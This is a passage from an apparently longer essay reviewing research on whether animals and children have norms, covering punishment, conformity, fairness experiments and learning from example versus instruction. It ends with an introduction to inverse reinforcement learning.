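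The children's behavior is only loosely comparable to that of chimpanzees. The children gave up nothing and risked nothing by punishing a doll. They had also heard years of talk about hitting, and an experimenter narrated every attack aloud. Kenward and Östh had designed two studies in which children would believe the punishment was real, but the ethics board rejected both.

Studies of infants reduce the role of language, though infants do hear people speak. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2022), eight-month-olds could make a stone crush a character on a screen by looking at it. Across five experiments with 120 infants, they directed the stone at characters that had behaved antisocially. If they meant to do so, the tendency appears before children can talk. However, it is hard to be sure what the infants meant by looking, and looking required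 no sacrifice from them.

### How readily adults punish

Adults will pay to punish in laboratory games, but less readily for others than for themselves. In an experiment in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, one player entrusted money to another, who could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. Participants were less likely to punish a stingy player, and spent less on punishment, when someone else had lost the money than when they had lost it themselves.

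Heyes accepts that people have a motive to punish wrongdoing for its own sake, but argues that costly punishment is rare and evolutionarily old. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, question its function, noting that it often provokes retaliation and that people often use it to catch up with the target or get ahead. Some punishment that appears to enforce fairness would then be a form of competition. So it is too simple to say that chimpanzees punish for themselves while humans punish for everyone.

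Some of the punishment in the trust experiment was hidden, so the target would never learn of it and could not be deterred. People punished less in that case, but they still punished unfair players more than fair ones, including when someone else was the victim. Self-protection can't easily explain this difference. A comparable test for chimpanzees would let a robbed animal destroy food the thief didn't know it was going to get.

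## Can a group have norms without language?

People who punish a cheat for wronging someone else seem to be upholding a standard. Some researchers regard such punishment as essential to a norm, or as the only convincing sign of one. Because chimpanzees seldom do it, these researchers doubt that any animal group has norms. Others think a group can maintain a standard in subtler ways, such as being friendlier to members that conform.

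### When a shared habit becomes a norm

Animals in a group can behave alike without influencing one another, as people do when they all take shelter from the rain. Copying makes a habit social, but a habit can spread this way even if the others don't mind when one animal does things differently.

*In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) separates norms from habits by defining a normative regularity as a "socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community." Conformity here means only that the behavior is common and predictable, and the behavior can differ by role, as when ant queens lay eggs and workers don't. The community can be as small as a pair. Social maintenance means that individuals keep to the pattern because of how others react when they do or don't. The reactions can be penalties, such as an attack or a refusal to cooperate,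 or rewards, such as company and higher status. The animals don't have to intend to enforce the pattern. If they avoid a groupmate because its odd behavior confuses them, and it conforms as a result, they have maintained the pattern.

The female cleaner fish holds back from prawn mainly when her partner is in sight. Her restraint would meet this definition, with the pair as a community of two, because his reactions seem to maintain the pattern whether or not she values leaving prawn alone. So a group can have a normative regularity that none of its members cares about.

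The definition includes Mormon crickets, which keep marching because they risk being eaten by the crickets behind them if they stop. Critics take this as proof that the definition is too broad. Andrews and colleagues reply that they made it broad on purpose, because researchers disagree about which mental processes lie behind human norms and a narrower definition would have to assume an answer. They also compare the crickets to people on a crowded escalator, where everyone walks because anyone who stands still gets bumped from behind, and nobody needs to think about a rule.

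The escalator example is a good reply to the claim that only insects behave this way, but it also shows how little we can infer from a normative regularity about the minds of those who follow it.

### Eating what the locals eat

Researchers can look for social maintenance by watching how group members treat animals that conform and animals that don't, or by checking whether animals conform less when no other group member is watching. They have done neither for most of the candidate norms in animals.

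The vervet monkeys that switched corn colors are the best-known candidate. In *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions*, van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten (2013) made one color bitter until each group had learned to avoid it. Months later, they offered both colors without the bitter taste. According to University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*, 26 of 27 infants first ate only the color their mothers preferred. Ten males happened to move to a group with the opposite preference. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* recounts that nine of them switched as soon as no higher-ranking monkey kept them from choosing freely.

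A newcomer could switch for two reasons. He may treat the residents' choice as information, since they know the local food and he doesn't. Psychologists call this informational conformity, and it involves no pressure. Or he may copy the residents so that they will accept him, which would be normative conformity. The same review mentions an experiment in which macaques were friendlier to those that copied them, so copying might well help a newcomer gain acceptance. The review concludes that the corn experiment can't separate the two explanations, and suggests testing males where the ranges of two groups overlap. A male would already know the food there, so he would have less need to learn from the residents.

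Nobody recorded whether the residents treated the nine better than the one that held out, and a comparison with a single holdout would have meant little. Later evidence suggests that vervets copy others to gain information. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* reports that wild vervets learning to open peanuts copied the technique that worked best and the technique of high-ranking monkeys. It found only weak evidence that they copied the majority.

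Habit can also look like conformity. In some earlier primate experiments, animals that had discovered a new technique later went back to the one their group used. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) stick to what they have learned* points out that these animals had learned the group's technique first, so they may just have returned to an old habit. Two chimpanzee experiments that avoided this problem found no conformity. The vervet males' behavior is harder to explain by habit because they gave up the one they had learned first.

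In another experiment that Westra and colleagues describe, the top-ranking female in a chimpanzee group learned to trade one kind of token for carrot. Most of the others discovered that they could trade a second kind for grapes, which they liked better, but they kept trading for carrot. Because they already knew about the grapes, they were unlikely to be following her for information about which token was better. Westra and colleagues propose letting chimpanzees choose in private to test whether habit or social pressure explains the behavior. A chimpanzee acting from habit should still pick carrot, while one worried about the others' reactions should switch to grapes.

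### Customs, play and the killing of infants

The female chimpanzees at a zoo in Arnhem, but not the males, have a custom of walking with their arms crossed, which slows them down. The custom was more than 20 years old when two new females joined the group. Goldsborough, Webb and colleagues (2021) report in *Zoo-housed female chimpanzee adopts local female-specific tradition* that one of them quickly took it up and the other did not. Two years later, the one that had copied the walk seemed better integrated.

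If the residents accepted her because of the walk, they were rewarding conformity. But a sociable chimpanzee might both copy others more and make friends more easily. Westra and colleagues say researchers would need to track whether the residents' behavior changed after the newcomer's did, and to account for other ways of making friends, such as grooming. Even with those checks, two animals would be too few to show that the walk led to acceptance.

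The grooming handclasp, in which two chimpanzees clasp hands overhead while grooming each other, seems to be a custom without a norm. *Biased cultural transmission of a social custom in chimpanzees* (Van Leeuwen and Hoppitt, 2023) found that two communities preferred different styles and that older and dominant chimpanzees had more influence over their partners' style. The researchers saw no sign that other chimpanzees disapproved of those with a style of their own. In Popular Science's *Popular chimpanzees set hand-holding trends for the whole group*, one of the researchers says that individual styles have never led to "any conflicts or agitations."

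A norm against killing infants would be closer to morality. *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide* (Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues, 2015) found that captive chimpanzees watched videos of infanticide among unfamiliar chimpanzees for longer than other scenes. The news site The Quint reports only limited evidence that the videos aroused the viewers. Rudolf von Rohr suggests that chimpanzees notice violations in any group but respond emotionally only in their own. That may be right, but the viewers couldn't penalize the chimpanzees on screen, so the experiment could not have shown social maintenance.

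Chimpanzees sometimes step in when others attack an infant, but not always. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a case from 2016 in which an adult male seized and ate a six-day-old infant. Three adult females besides the mother were in the party, and none of the three stepped in. They may not have cared, or they may have been afraid of him. People also break norms, and bystanders don't always dare to object, so one such case is weak evidence about whether the group had a norm.

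There is at least some evidence of a penalty for unrestrained play. Large dogs hold back when playing with small ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites reports that other dogs tend to exclude those that play too roughly. A dog that walks away from a rough partner may only be avoiding pain, but its motive doesn't matter under the broad definition. Researchers would still have to show that the exclusion makes dogs play more gently, since large dogs might hold back anyway.

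Female vervets may fit the definition most closely, because they use both rewards and penalties. Andrews and colleagues report that females groom males that join in fights against neighboring groups and attack males that don't. But males attack females that start such fights. This looks more like a conflict of interest between the sexes than a standard the whole group shares.

### Five levels of rule-following

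Philosophers who find the cricket example absurd usually object that the crickets aren't following a rule. Andrews and colleagues treat rule-following as a matter of degree and distinguish five levels.

| Level | What guides the behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergent regularity | Shared biology, with very little mental representation | A Mormon cricket that keeps marching |
| 2. Implicit representation | Tendencies built up from past rewards and penalties | A young monkey that has stopped grabbing food from adults that bite |
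| 3. Non-propositional representation | A mental map or practiced movement, with a feeling of getting it right or wrong | A toolmaker who senses that a blow has gone wrong |
| 4. Propositional representation | A thought with parts that can be recombined, like words in a sentence | A baboon that keeps track of who outranks whom |
| 5. Public statement | Words that people can use to teach and dispute the rule | "Drive on the right" |

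Level 5 is probably unique to humans, and researchers disagree about whether any animal reaches level 4. The argument for baboons is that a ranking repeats the same relation, "outranks", across many different pairs, and a baboon that grasps it may be thinking in something like sentences. Level 3 is also disputed. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that human ancestors evolved this kind of control as they learned to make standardized tools, and later used it for social rules. Andrews and Westra think it is widespread among animals, and cite how carefully chimpanzees choose sticks for catching termites.

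The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) explains that if the mind stored norms only as sentences in a language such as English, infants and animals could not have any, and language would have had to evolve before norms. People also follow unstated norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, which would be hard to explain if norms were stored only this way.

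Why an animal follows a rule is a separate question from how it represents the rule. Andrews and colleagues also rank motives, from immediate gain, through an expected favor in return and concern for reputation, to conformity for its own sake. Cleaner fish are a rare animal example of concern for reputation, since they treat a client better when other potential clients are watching. An animal that conformed for its own sake would keep to the pattern even when doing so left it worse off and no others were watching. An animal that values what the norm protects should behave the same way, although a strong habit could also produce this behavior for a while.

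### What else a norm might require

Many theorists think a norm requires more than a pattern and some pressure. They disagree about what is missing.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces norms to a sense of "we". Two children building a tower together can see it as something *we* are doing, and each may then feel that she owes it to the other to do her part. Tomasello calls this ability shared intentionality. He argues that it evolved only in humans and later widened from pairs to whole groups, so that people could think about what "we" expect of every member. He thinks chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together are each pursuing their own meal and using the others to get it. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014) also treat norms as uniquely human in *The emergence of human prosociality*. They describe norms as aligning people with their group, and empathy as aligning them with individuals.

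Against this, researchers have seen chimpanzees, bonobos and dogs try to draw a partner back into an interrupted joint activity. Tomasello's supporters had taken such attempts as a sign of shared intentionality. But an animal may do this because it wants the activity to continue, without feeling that its partner owes it anything. A more serious difficulty for the theory is that people seem to follow many norms without a joint project in mind. For example, they can keep a polite distance from each other without thinking of it as something they are doing together.

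Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, sets a higher standard. She holds that morality consists in judging what one ought to do and acting on that judgment, which requires stepping back from a desire and asking whether it is a good reason to act. An animal that can't do this will do whatever it most wants to do. It may be very kind, but it can't judge whether it should act as it does.

Young children would fail this test, and many adults might too. Korsgaard could reply that what matters is the ability to reflect, even if one doesn't always use it. Mark Rowlands, a philosopher who argues that animals act for moral reasons, has an objection that this reply doesn't answer. Reflection is supposed to give us control over our desires, but a thought about a desire is itself a mental state, so we can ask what gives us control over that thought. If we need a further thought to control it, the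 same problem arises again. If we don't, it is unclear why we needed a thought to control the desire.

Andrews asks for much less. Her theory, naïve normativity, has four requirements. An animal must recognize agents, tell members of its group from outsiders, learn local traditions from others, and be sensitive to whether behavior is appropriate under those traditions. This sensitivity consists of feelings, such as being upset when someone breaks with custom. She argues that many animals clearly meet the first three requirements.

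The fourth is the hardest to show, because an animal can be upset by behavior it merely dislikes or didn't expect. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (Westra and Andrews, 2022) summarizes the position of Laura Schlingloff and Richard Moore, who argue that simpler processes can explain every chimpanzee behavior that others have called a norm. The infanticide videos give Andrews little support on this point, since the chimpanzees looked for a long time but showed little sign of being upset.

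De Waal thought that apes have the building blocks of morality, including empathy, sympathy and some sense of how others should treat them. But he was "reluctant to call a chimpanzee a 'moral being'", because he saw little evidence that animals judge conduct that doesn't affect them. He argued that human moral judgment can be disinterested, as when we condemn the mistreatment of someone we will never meet.

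This fits most of the evidence on punishment, though the males that policed fights in Gossau are a possible exception. De Waal's account doesn't explain how building blocks such as sympathy develop into morality. Korsgaard would say that no amount of sympathy adds up to a duty, since one can have a duty toward someone for whom one feels nothing. If she is right, apes may have feelings that support morality in humans without being partway to having norms.

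Heyes argues that only explicit norms depend on language, and she calls the talk that produces them "norm commentary." A group without such talk could still have patterns of behavior that its members reward or penalize, but they could not argue about whether a pattern was good or decide to change it.

Children learn many norms without anyone setting out to teach them, which Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich can cite to support their view that humans inherit specialized machinery for norms. But this is also compatible with Heyes's view, since adults convey norms without meaning to. Infants who can't yet talk might provide a better test. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* used characters that responded to others with approval or disapproval. The researchers report no effect on how long infants looked, and acknowledge that their main result could mean infants were tracking who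 liked whom rather than norms.

### Copying pointless steps

If an adult taps a box twice with a stick before opening the lid to take out a toy, many children will tap the box too, even though the tapping does nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and some think it helps children learn norms. Customs and rituals often have no visible purpose, so a learner who copied only what worked would miss them. Several experiments seemed to show that apes leave out the pointless steps, and some philosophers took this as a reason to doubt that animals have norms.

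The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections to both halves of this argument. Some researchers question the evidence that animals don't over-imitate, and others have studied the behavior in dogs. Outside the laboratory, chimpanzees pick up behavior with no obvious use. Besides the crossed-arm walk, Westra and colleagues mention chimpanzees that wear a blade of grass in one ear. These cases differ from the box experiment, in which a useless step is part of a useful task, but they make it hard to argue that chimpanzees copy only what works.

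Over-imitation is also doubtful evidence of a norm. A child may tap the box because she thinks the tapping matters, because it is fun, or because she wants to please the adult. A dog that copies its owner might have similar motives. A child's objection when someone else leaves out the step is better evidence, as with the three-year-olds and the puppet. A learner could also acquire plenty of norms without over-imitating, just from being penalized for breaking them.

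### A pattern in a group or a thought in a head

Much of this disagreement persists because the two sides are trying to explain different things. Westra and Andrews separate normative regularities, which are patterns in a group, from what they call "ought-thought", an individual's capacity to learn, follow and enforce norms. Many theorists hold that a pattern is a norm only if ought-thought produces it. But they disagree about whether ought-thought consists of rules in the mind, beliefs about what others expect, feelings or a sense of "we".

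As a result, no experiment could satisfy them all. Suppose researchers ruled out every simpler explanation and showed that chimpanzees represent a rule against harming infants. Korsgaard and Tomasello would still say that representing a rule isn't enough, while Andrews would say it wasn't necessary in the first place.

Westra and colleagues want to study patterns of behavior first and the psychology behind them afterward. They point to the debate over animal culture, which stalled in the 1990s because many psychologists insisted that culture required teaching and imitation. Once researchers agreed to look for traditions that animals learn from one another, whatever the mechanism, they found them in species from chimpanzees to fruit flies. Skeptics can reply that researchers made this progress by changing what "culture" meant, and that a definition of norms broad enough to include crickets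 likewise changes what "norm" means.

The choice of definition affects what evidence researchers would need. If a norm is a pattern in a group, they could establish that vervets have one about corn by recording how the residents treat a monkey that eats the wrong color, and whether that treatment makes it switch. If a norm is a thought, they would still have to find out whether the residents believed the monkey had done something wrong.

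## What do people learn by watching, and what by being told?

Psychologists can study norms more directly in people than in monkeys. They can give children in several societies the same fairness test, and control whether a learner sees what an adult does, hears what the adult thinks of it, or both. Since the learners have all grown up with language, the experiments can show what an example or a remark adds, but not what people would learn without words.

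### Turning down treats in seven societies

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. Each pair sat face to face at a device with two trays, where an experimenter placed treats. One child decided for both, pulling a green handle to deliver the treats or a red handle to tip them all into a bowl, so that neither child got any.

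Each child with the handles made 16 decisions. In half of them, both children were offered one treat each. In the other half, some deciders were offered one treat while their partner would get four, and others were offered four while their partner would get one. The researchers looked for inequity aversion by checking whether children refused the unequal offers more often than the equal ones.

Children in all seven societies refused to accept less than their partner. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, and by about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. In just three societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, children also refused to accept more than their partner, and they started several years later.

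If an aversion to getting more than others just matured with age, it should appear everywhere at roughly the same time. Blake concludes that the pattern suggests children learn this aversion, but that the cause is unknown. The researchers propose that North American parents encourage independence, which may make children care earlier about their reputation among their peers. Another possibility is that societies where strangers often trade have stronger norms of equal division. The Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on their own ideas of fairness. Testing Ugandan children in other kinds of schools would help to check this.

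The evidence for culture is suggestive, but it comes only from comparing seven places that differ in many ways. The age ranges also differed between countries, and the researchers note that the aversion may appear in adolescence or adulthood in places where they didn't find it in children.

A child who refuses to get less also gives up only one treat, while a child who refuses to get more gives up four. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where α is the dislike of having less and β the dislike of having more, the first refusal requires α to be above ⅓ and the second requires β to be above 1⅓. A child with both at 1 would refuse only to get less, even though she disliked the two kinds of inequality equally. This could help explain why refusing an advantage comes later, though not why it appeared in only some societies.

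Refusing an advantage isn't generous either, because the partner loses a treat too. A child in Senegal who accepts four treats when her partner gets one may care a good deal about him and want him to have it.

Other tests also suggest that the details matter. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) found that Finnish children aged 6 to 8 would rather throw a spare item away than keep it for themselves, as would five-year-olds. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* reports that even adults' willingness to refuse an advantage in the children's game depends on the reward.

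The aversion to getting less appeared in every society, so it could be inherited, but children everywhere also have rivals. Blake and colleagues suggest that children may refuse a smaller share to keep their status, and that Maya children may start refusing later because their close-knit village has less competition. Frustration may also contribute, as in the disappointment hypothesis for animals. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* points out that people also turn down a poor share when their choice has no effect on anyone else.

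Even if culture explains people's aversion to getting more than others, they could learn it from example, talk or both. Finding out which requires an experiment that controls what learners see and hear.

### A Teacher who turns down money

Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, tried to teach American adults the rarer aversion, which is to getting more than the other person. The 200 participants in their first experiment began by playing the ultimatum game as receivers. They accepted or rejected proposed splits of 100 cents, knowing that a rejection left both players with nothing. In a 30:70 offer, the proposer would keep 30 cents and the participant would get 70.

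Each participant then made 100 decisions on behalf of another receiver, the "Teacher". After each decision, the participant found out whether the Teacher would have accepted or rejected the offer. Half the participants had an egalitarian Teacher, who usually rejected any unequal split. The other half had a one-sided Teacher, who rejected only splits that left the Teacher with less. Finally, the participants played for themselves again, with no Teacher.

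| Offer (proposer:receiver) | Egalitarian Teacher rejected | Change in participants' own rejections | One-sided Teacher rejected | Change in participants' own rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 90% | +14 points | 90% | +18 points |
| 70:30 | 75% | +12 | 75% | +14 |
| 50:50 | 0% | +3 | 0% | +2 |
| 30:70 | 75% | +9 | 0% | −1 |
| 10:90 | 90% | +12 | 0% | −3 |

The last two rows matter most because they cover the offers on which the Teachers disagreed. The two groups' changes differed by 10 percentage points for 30:70 offers (p = 0.013) and by 15 points for 10:90 offers (p < 0.001). The egalitarian Teacher's group also came to rate these offers about one point less fair, on a seven-point scale, than the other group did.

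However, participants with the egalitarian Teacher still accepted most 10:90 offers at the end, so they had not become egalitarians. Their rejection rate rose from about 8 percent at the start to about 20 percent at the end.

In a second experiment, also with 200 people, the participants got no feedback on the most unequal offers. The egalitarian Teacher's group could learn that the Teacher disliked 30:70 splits but had to guess the Teacher's view of 10:90 splits. When participants later played for themselves, the groups again differed on 10:90 offers, by 12 points (p = 0.004). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that people had learned a general preference and applied it to a case the Teacher never commented on.

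Rejections of 10:90 offers rose by 6 points among people with the egalitarian Teacher (p = 0.06, not quite significant) and fell by 6 points among people with the one-sided Teacher (p = 0.035), so each group accounted for about half of the difference between them. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper argued that participants may have learned to accept such offers from the one-sided Teacher and learned nothing from the egalitarian one.

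The first experiment is less open to this objection, since nearly all of the difference came from the egalitarian Teacher's group. But people may feel guiltier as they keep accepting lopsided offers, and a Teacher who happily accepts such offers could relieve that guilt. A third group with no Teacher would have shown how much people change on their own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the lack of such a group, though they note that in their earlier work on low offers, people with an indifferent Teacher changed little. The journal's assessment of *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* calls the work potentially important but the evidence "incomplete".

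The participants also had much more to go on than the Teacher's behavior. They received a correction or a confirmation after every decision, and in three rounds out of five they also saw the Teacher rate the offer on a scale from "strongly unfair" to "strongly fair", so the Teacher was telling them in words what was wrong with it. A test of learning from behavior alone would let people watch the Teacher turn down money, without ratings or corrections. Since the participants played for themselves again in the same session, nobody knows whether the change lasted or carried over to anything besides this game.

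### A preference or a list of answers

The researchers also asked what the participants had learned about the Teacher. In plain reinforcement learning, a participant keeps a separate score for each response to each kind of offer. If she rejects a 30:70 offer and the Teacher agrees, her score for rejecting 30:70 offers moves toward 1, and if the Teacher disagrees it moves toward 0:

new score = old score + η × (result − old score)

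The result is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and η sets how fast she learns. With η at 0.2, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one agreement and 0.68 after two. Her score for rejecting 10:90 offers doesn't change, so she has learned a list of separate answers.

In the rival model, the participant assumes that the Teacher has fixed levels of envy and guilt, the α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and uses the feedback to estimate them. The model measures inequality as the distance from an even 50. An offer of 70 is then worth 70 − 20β to the Teacher, who rejects it if that is below zero. So if the Teacher rejects 70, β must be above 3.5. An offer of 90 is worth 90 − 40β, which is below zero whenever β is above 2.25. A participant who sees the Teacher reject 70 can therefore work out that the Teacher would reject 90 too.

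These thresholds also make sense of an odd result in the second experiment. The groups differed by only about 6 points for 30:70 offers, which the Teacher had commented on, but by 12 for 10:90 offers, which the Teacher hadn't. If a participant's own β rose from 2 to 3, she would start rejecting 10:90 offers but would still accept 30:70 offers.

The envy-and-guilt model fitted people's choices better than plain reinforcement learning in both experiments. It also beat a version of reinforcement learning in which feedback on one offer partly carried over to similar offers. However, in the first experiment, a model with fixed envy and guilt and no learning also beat plain reinforcement learning. Some of the winning model's advantage must therefore come from assuming that people already dislike unequal splits, not from how it learns.

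The reviewer pointed out that participants could have generalized without thinking about the Teacher's feelings, by learning only that the Teacher was more likely to reject an offer the further it was from even. Zhang and colleagues agreed that a model of this kind could reproduce the results. The reviewer also noticed that Zhang and colleagues' model can't fully learn from the Teacher. When the Teacher rejects an offer of 30, the model raises its estimate of envy only to the point where accepting and rejecting are equally attractive. Under this model, a participant who started below that point would never reject such offers more than half the time, although the Teacher rejected 75 percent of them.

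So people probably learned something more general than a list of answers, but it may have been a simple pattern in the Teacher's replies rather than a theory of what the Teacher cared about.

### Preaching and practicing

Older experiments separated what an adult did from what the adult said more cleanly. In 1970, James Bryan and Nancy Walbek had schoolchildren watch an adult win prizes in a game and either give some to charity or keep them all. The adult also urged generosity, urged greed, or talked about something neutral. When the children played, how much they gave depended on what the adult had done and not on what the adult had said, though the words did affect what the children thought of the adult.

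J. Philippe Rushton ran a similar experiment in 1975 with 140 children aged 7 to 11. When an adult's words and actions conflicted, the children mostly followed the actions. After watching an adult keep the winnings, they gave little, even if the adult had told them that people ought to share. The adult's example still affected how much they gave two months later.

Examples don't always work, though. In another experiment, 54 kindergartners and 54 sixth graders won a small amount of money and could donate some of it. The older children gave more, but neither an adult's behavior nor an adult's urging made a significant difference.

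Preaching may do so little partly because children have heard it before. Blake and colleagues note that American preschoolers already know they are supposed to share equally, but are reluctant to do it when it would leave them worse off than someone else. Telling such a child to share gives her no new information, whereas watching an adult keep everything suggests to her that people who know the rule don't always follow it and that nothing bad happens to them when they break it.

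An experiment by Blake (2016) fits this explanation. Parents of 163 children in the United States and 154 in India gave away either a lot or very little while their children watched, and then the children decided how much to give. A stingy parent made children stingier in both countries, but a generous parent made them more generous only in India.

In the Templeton Foundation's *Fair or frugal how we learn to give*, Blake says that Indian children of five or six would give as many as nine of their ten candies after seeing an adult do so, while American children would give no more than half. The American children seem to have judged the example by a norm they already had, that giving half is fair and a parent who gives nine is being unusually kind, which others aren't obliged to copy. Indian children may have had no such limit, or may have felt more strongly that they should follow a parent.

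Telling children a norm can affect what they do when the norm is new to them. In an experiment that Bailey House and colleagues published in 2020, children in eight societies learned from an adult which of two ways of dividing rewards was right. Children became more responsive to this information in middle childhood, in much the same way in every society. At about the same age, their sharing began to differ between societies. Adults shared in line with what others in their society judged to be right. An earlier study by the same group, covered by the British Psychological Society, suggested that cultural norms matter most when helping requires a sacrifice. The seven societies also differed most over refusing treats when refusing required one.

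What the adult talks about also matters. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, Eisenberg and Geisheker had adults speak to third and fourth graders about sharing. Some appealed to empathy, some to what people ought to do, and some said nothing that favored sharing. Some speakers, such as the principal, had power over the children, and others did not. Appeals to empathy increased anonymous donations whoever made them, so the children were probably not just trying to please an important adult.

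Children can also change their behavior after being told something that includes no advice. In *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, Wang (2025) had 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 play the ultimatum game with an imaginary partner. Some read that the partner was a student living in extreme poverty and saw pictures of such a student's day, while the others read about an ordinary school day in a city. The children with the poor partner accepted more offers that favored the partner and rejected more that favored themselves. They also gave the partner more when they could later divide the coins as they liked.

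Wang attributes all of this to altruism, which plausibly explains the sharing and the low offers the children accepted. But it's a strange explanation for the high offers they rejected, because rejecting an offer left the poor partner with nothing. The children may have been refusing to profit from someone in need, or trying to signal that the split was wrong, without thinking about who would lose the coins.

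In these experiments, children learned from words what they could not have seen, such as that a stranger was poor or which of two unfamiliar choices others considered right. Words did much less to make children follow a rule they already knew when that meant giving something up. Examples were more effective at this, and they also showed children how much people actually give. But bad examples influenced children as well as good ones, and Blake's results suggest that children may copy the bad ones more readily.

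### A rule from a single act

Children sometimes treat a single example as a rule, even when nobody has told them it is one. Marco Schmidt and colleagues showed this in 2016 with three-year-olds. Each child watched an adult take an unfamiliar object out of a bag and do something simple and arbitrary with it. The adult did not teach the action, name it or say that it was the right way. When a puppet then did something different with the object, many children protested, as though the puppet had made a mistake. They were much less likely to protest if the adult's action had looked accidental.

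This is about as close as human experiments come to learning a norm from behavior alone. The children received no explanation, reward or penalty, and they applied what they had seen to someone else. An animal that only copied the adult would have had no reason to object to the puppet.

But seeing someone do something once can't show that it must be done that way. The adult might have been playing, or might have picked one of several acceptable ways to use the object. The children learned what the rule was from the adult's action, but they must have supplied the assumption that there was a rule themselves. They may have inherited a readiness to see norms, as Schmidt and colleagues suggest when they describe a natural tendency. Or they may have picked it up from the many remarks they had heard by the age of three about how to hold a spoon or put on a shoe, as Heyes would expect.

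This readiness has a drawback. The adult had no rule about the object, so the children had learned a norm that nobody held.

### How a run of cases narrows a rule

A learner who sees more examples need not jump to a conclusion. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues have argued that people learn the scope of moral rules by a kind of statistical reasoning. They wanted to explain why people take many rules to forbid doing something but not letting it happen, even though adults rarely explain the difference to children.

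Suppose a girl joins a playgroup and sees other children get scolded over building blocks. She considers two rules. The narrow one is "don't knock over other children's towers." The broad one is "don't let other children's towers fall," which also forbids leaving the door open for a dog that might knock one over, or failing to catch a tower that is tipping. In this example, there are ten equally common ways to break the broad rule, and only four of them involve knocking over another child's tower, which also breaks the narrow rule.

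Each of the four offenses has a 1 in 4 chance of being the next one she sees under the narrow rule, but only a 1 in 10 chance under the broad rule, which also covers the other six. A scolding for knocking over a tower is therefore 2.5 times as likely under the narrow rule. After *n* such scoldings and none for the other six offenses, the evidence favors the narrow rule by 2.5ⁿ to 1.

| Scoldings seen, all for knocking over towers | Evidence for the narrow rule | Its probability if both rules seemed equally likely at first | Its probability if the broad rule seemed ten times as likely at first |
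|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | 20% |
| 3 | 15.6 to 1 | 94% | 61% |
| 5 | 97.7 to 1 | 99% | 91% |

Every scolding she saw fits both rules, but the narrow rule is more likely because she would have seen other scoldings if the broad one were true. If she then sees even one child scolded for leaving the door open, she can conclude that the broad rule is the right one, since the narrow rule doesn't cover that case.

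The last column shows how much a learner's conclusion depends on what she believed beforehand. After one case, a girl who expected a broad rule still thinks it is probably broad, but after five she no longer does. Schmidt's three-year-olds had seen only one action, so their conclusion must have depended heavily on what they already assumed.

Nichols and colleagues tested adults with made-up rules. When every sample violation showed someone doing the forbidden thing, people tended to conclude that the rule covered only doing it. When the samples also included someone who let it happen, they tended to infer that the rule covered that too. People are therefore sensitive to the kind of evidence they should use according to the theory, though the experiments don't show that children learned their real moral rules this way.

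The reasoning also depends on which cases the learner sees. If adults notice when a child kicks a tower but not when one leaves a door open, the girl will see children scolded only for kicking, even if the adults hold the broad rule. She will become more and more confident of the wrong answer. One sentence from an adult, such as "you should have shut the door," would correct her.

The experimenters also told the adults which cases were violations. The girl in the playgroup gets the same information from the scoldings. Someone who watched only well-behaved children would see towers left standing and doors closed, and would have to guess whether a rule was the reason.

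## When can an observer work out the value behind a behavior?

An observer who guesses a rule from good behavior alone may never find out whether the guess is right. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a mathematical formulation of the observer's problem, so researchers can use it to prove which values an observer could identify with unlimited data.

### From rewards to behavior

IRL describes the world as a list of states. In each state an agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. The reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount factor, written γ, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ is ½, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 5. The agent's policy is its whole pattern of behavior, meaning how likely it is to take each action in every state.To work back from a policy to a reward function,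 the observer needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how an agent with given rewards would behave. The simplest is that the agent always takes the best action. Since people and animals make mistakes, many researchers instead assume Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

probability of an action = e^(*k* × its value) ÷ the sum of e^(*k* × value) over all available actions

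An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The number *k* measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Skalse and Abate also analyze a model in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. This model leads to a similar formula and could describe a traveler who takes a slow direct train because she might miss a connection on a faster route.

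The choice of model matters even in the lever example. Animal A valued the two levers at 2 and 1, and animal B valued them at 3 and 1. If they never make mistakes, both always press left. If they follow the Boltzmann formula with *k* = 1, A presses left 73 percent of the time and B 88 percent, because the difference between B's two values is larger. An observer who knew *k* could then tell them apart without changing what the levers deliver. But with *k* = 2, A would also press left 88 percent of the time, so an observer who doesn't know *k* can't tell whether an animal has a stronger preference or just makes fewer mistakes.

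Rawat and Rust describe how economists use nearly the same formula but explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that the chooser always picks the best option but knows things that the observer doesn't. A monkey that turns down one cucumber slice in twenty may have made a mistake, or it may have noticed that the slice was stale.

### Two squirrels with the same habits

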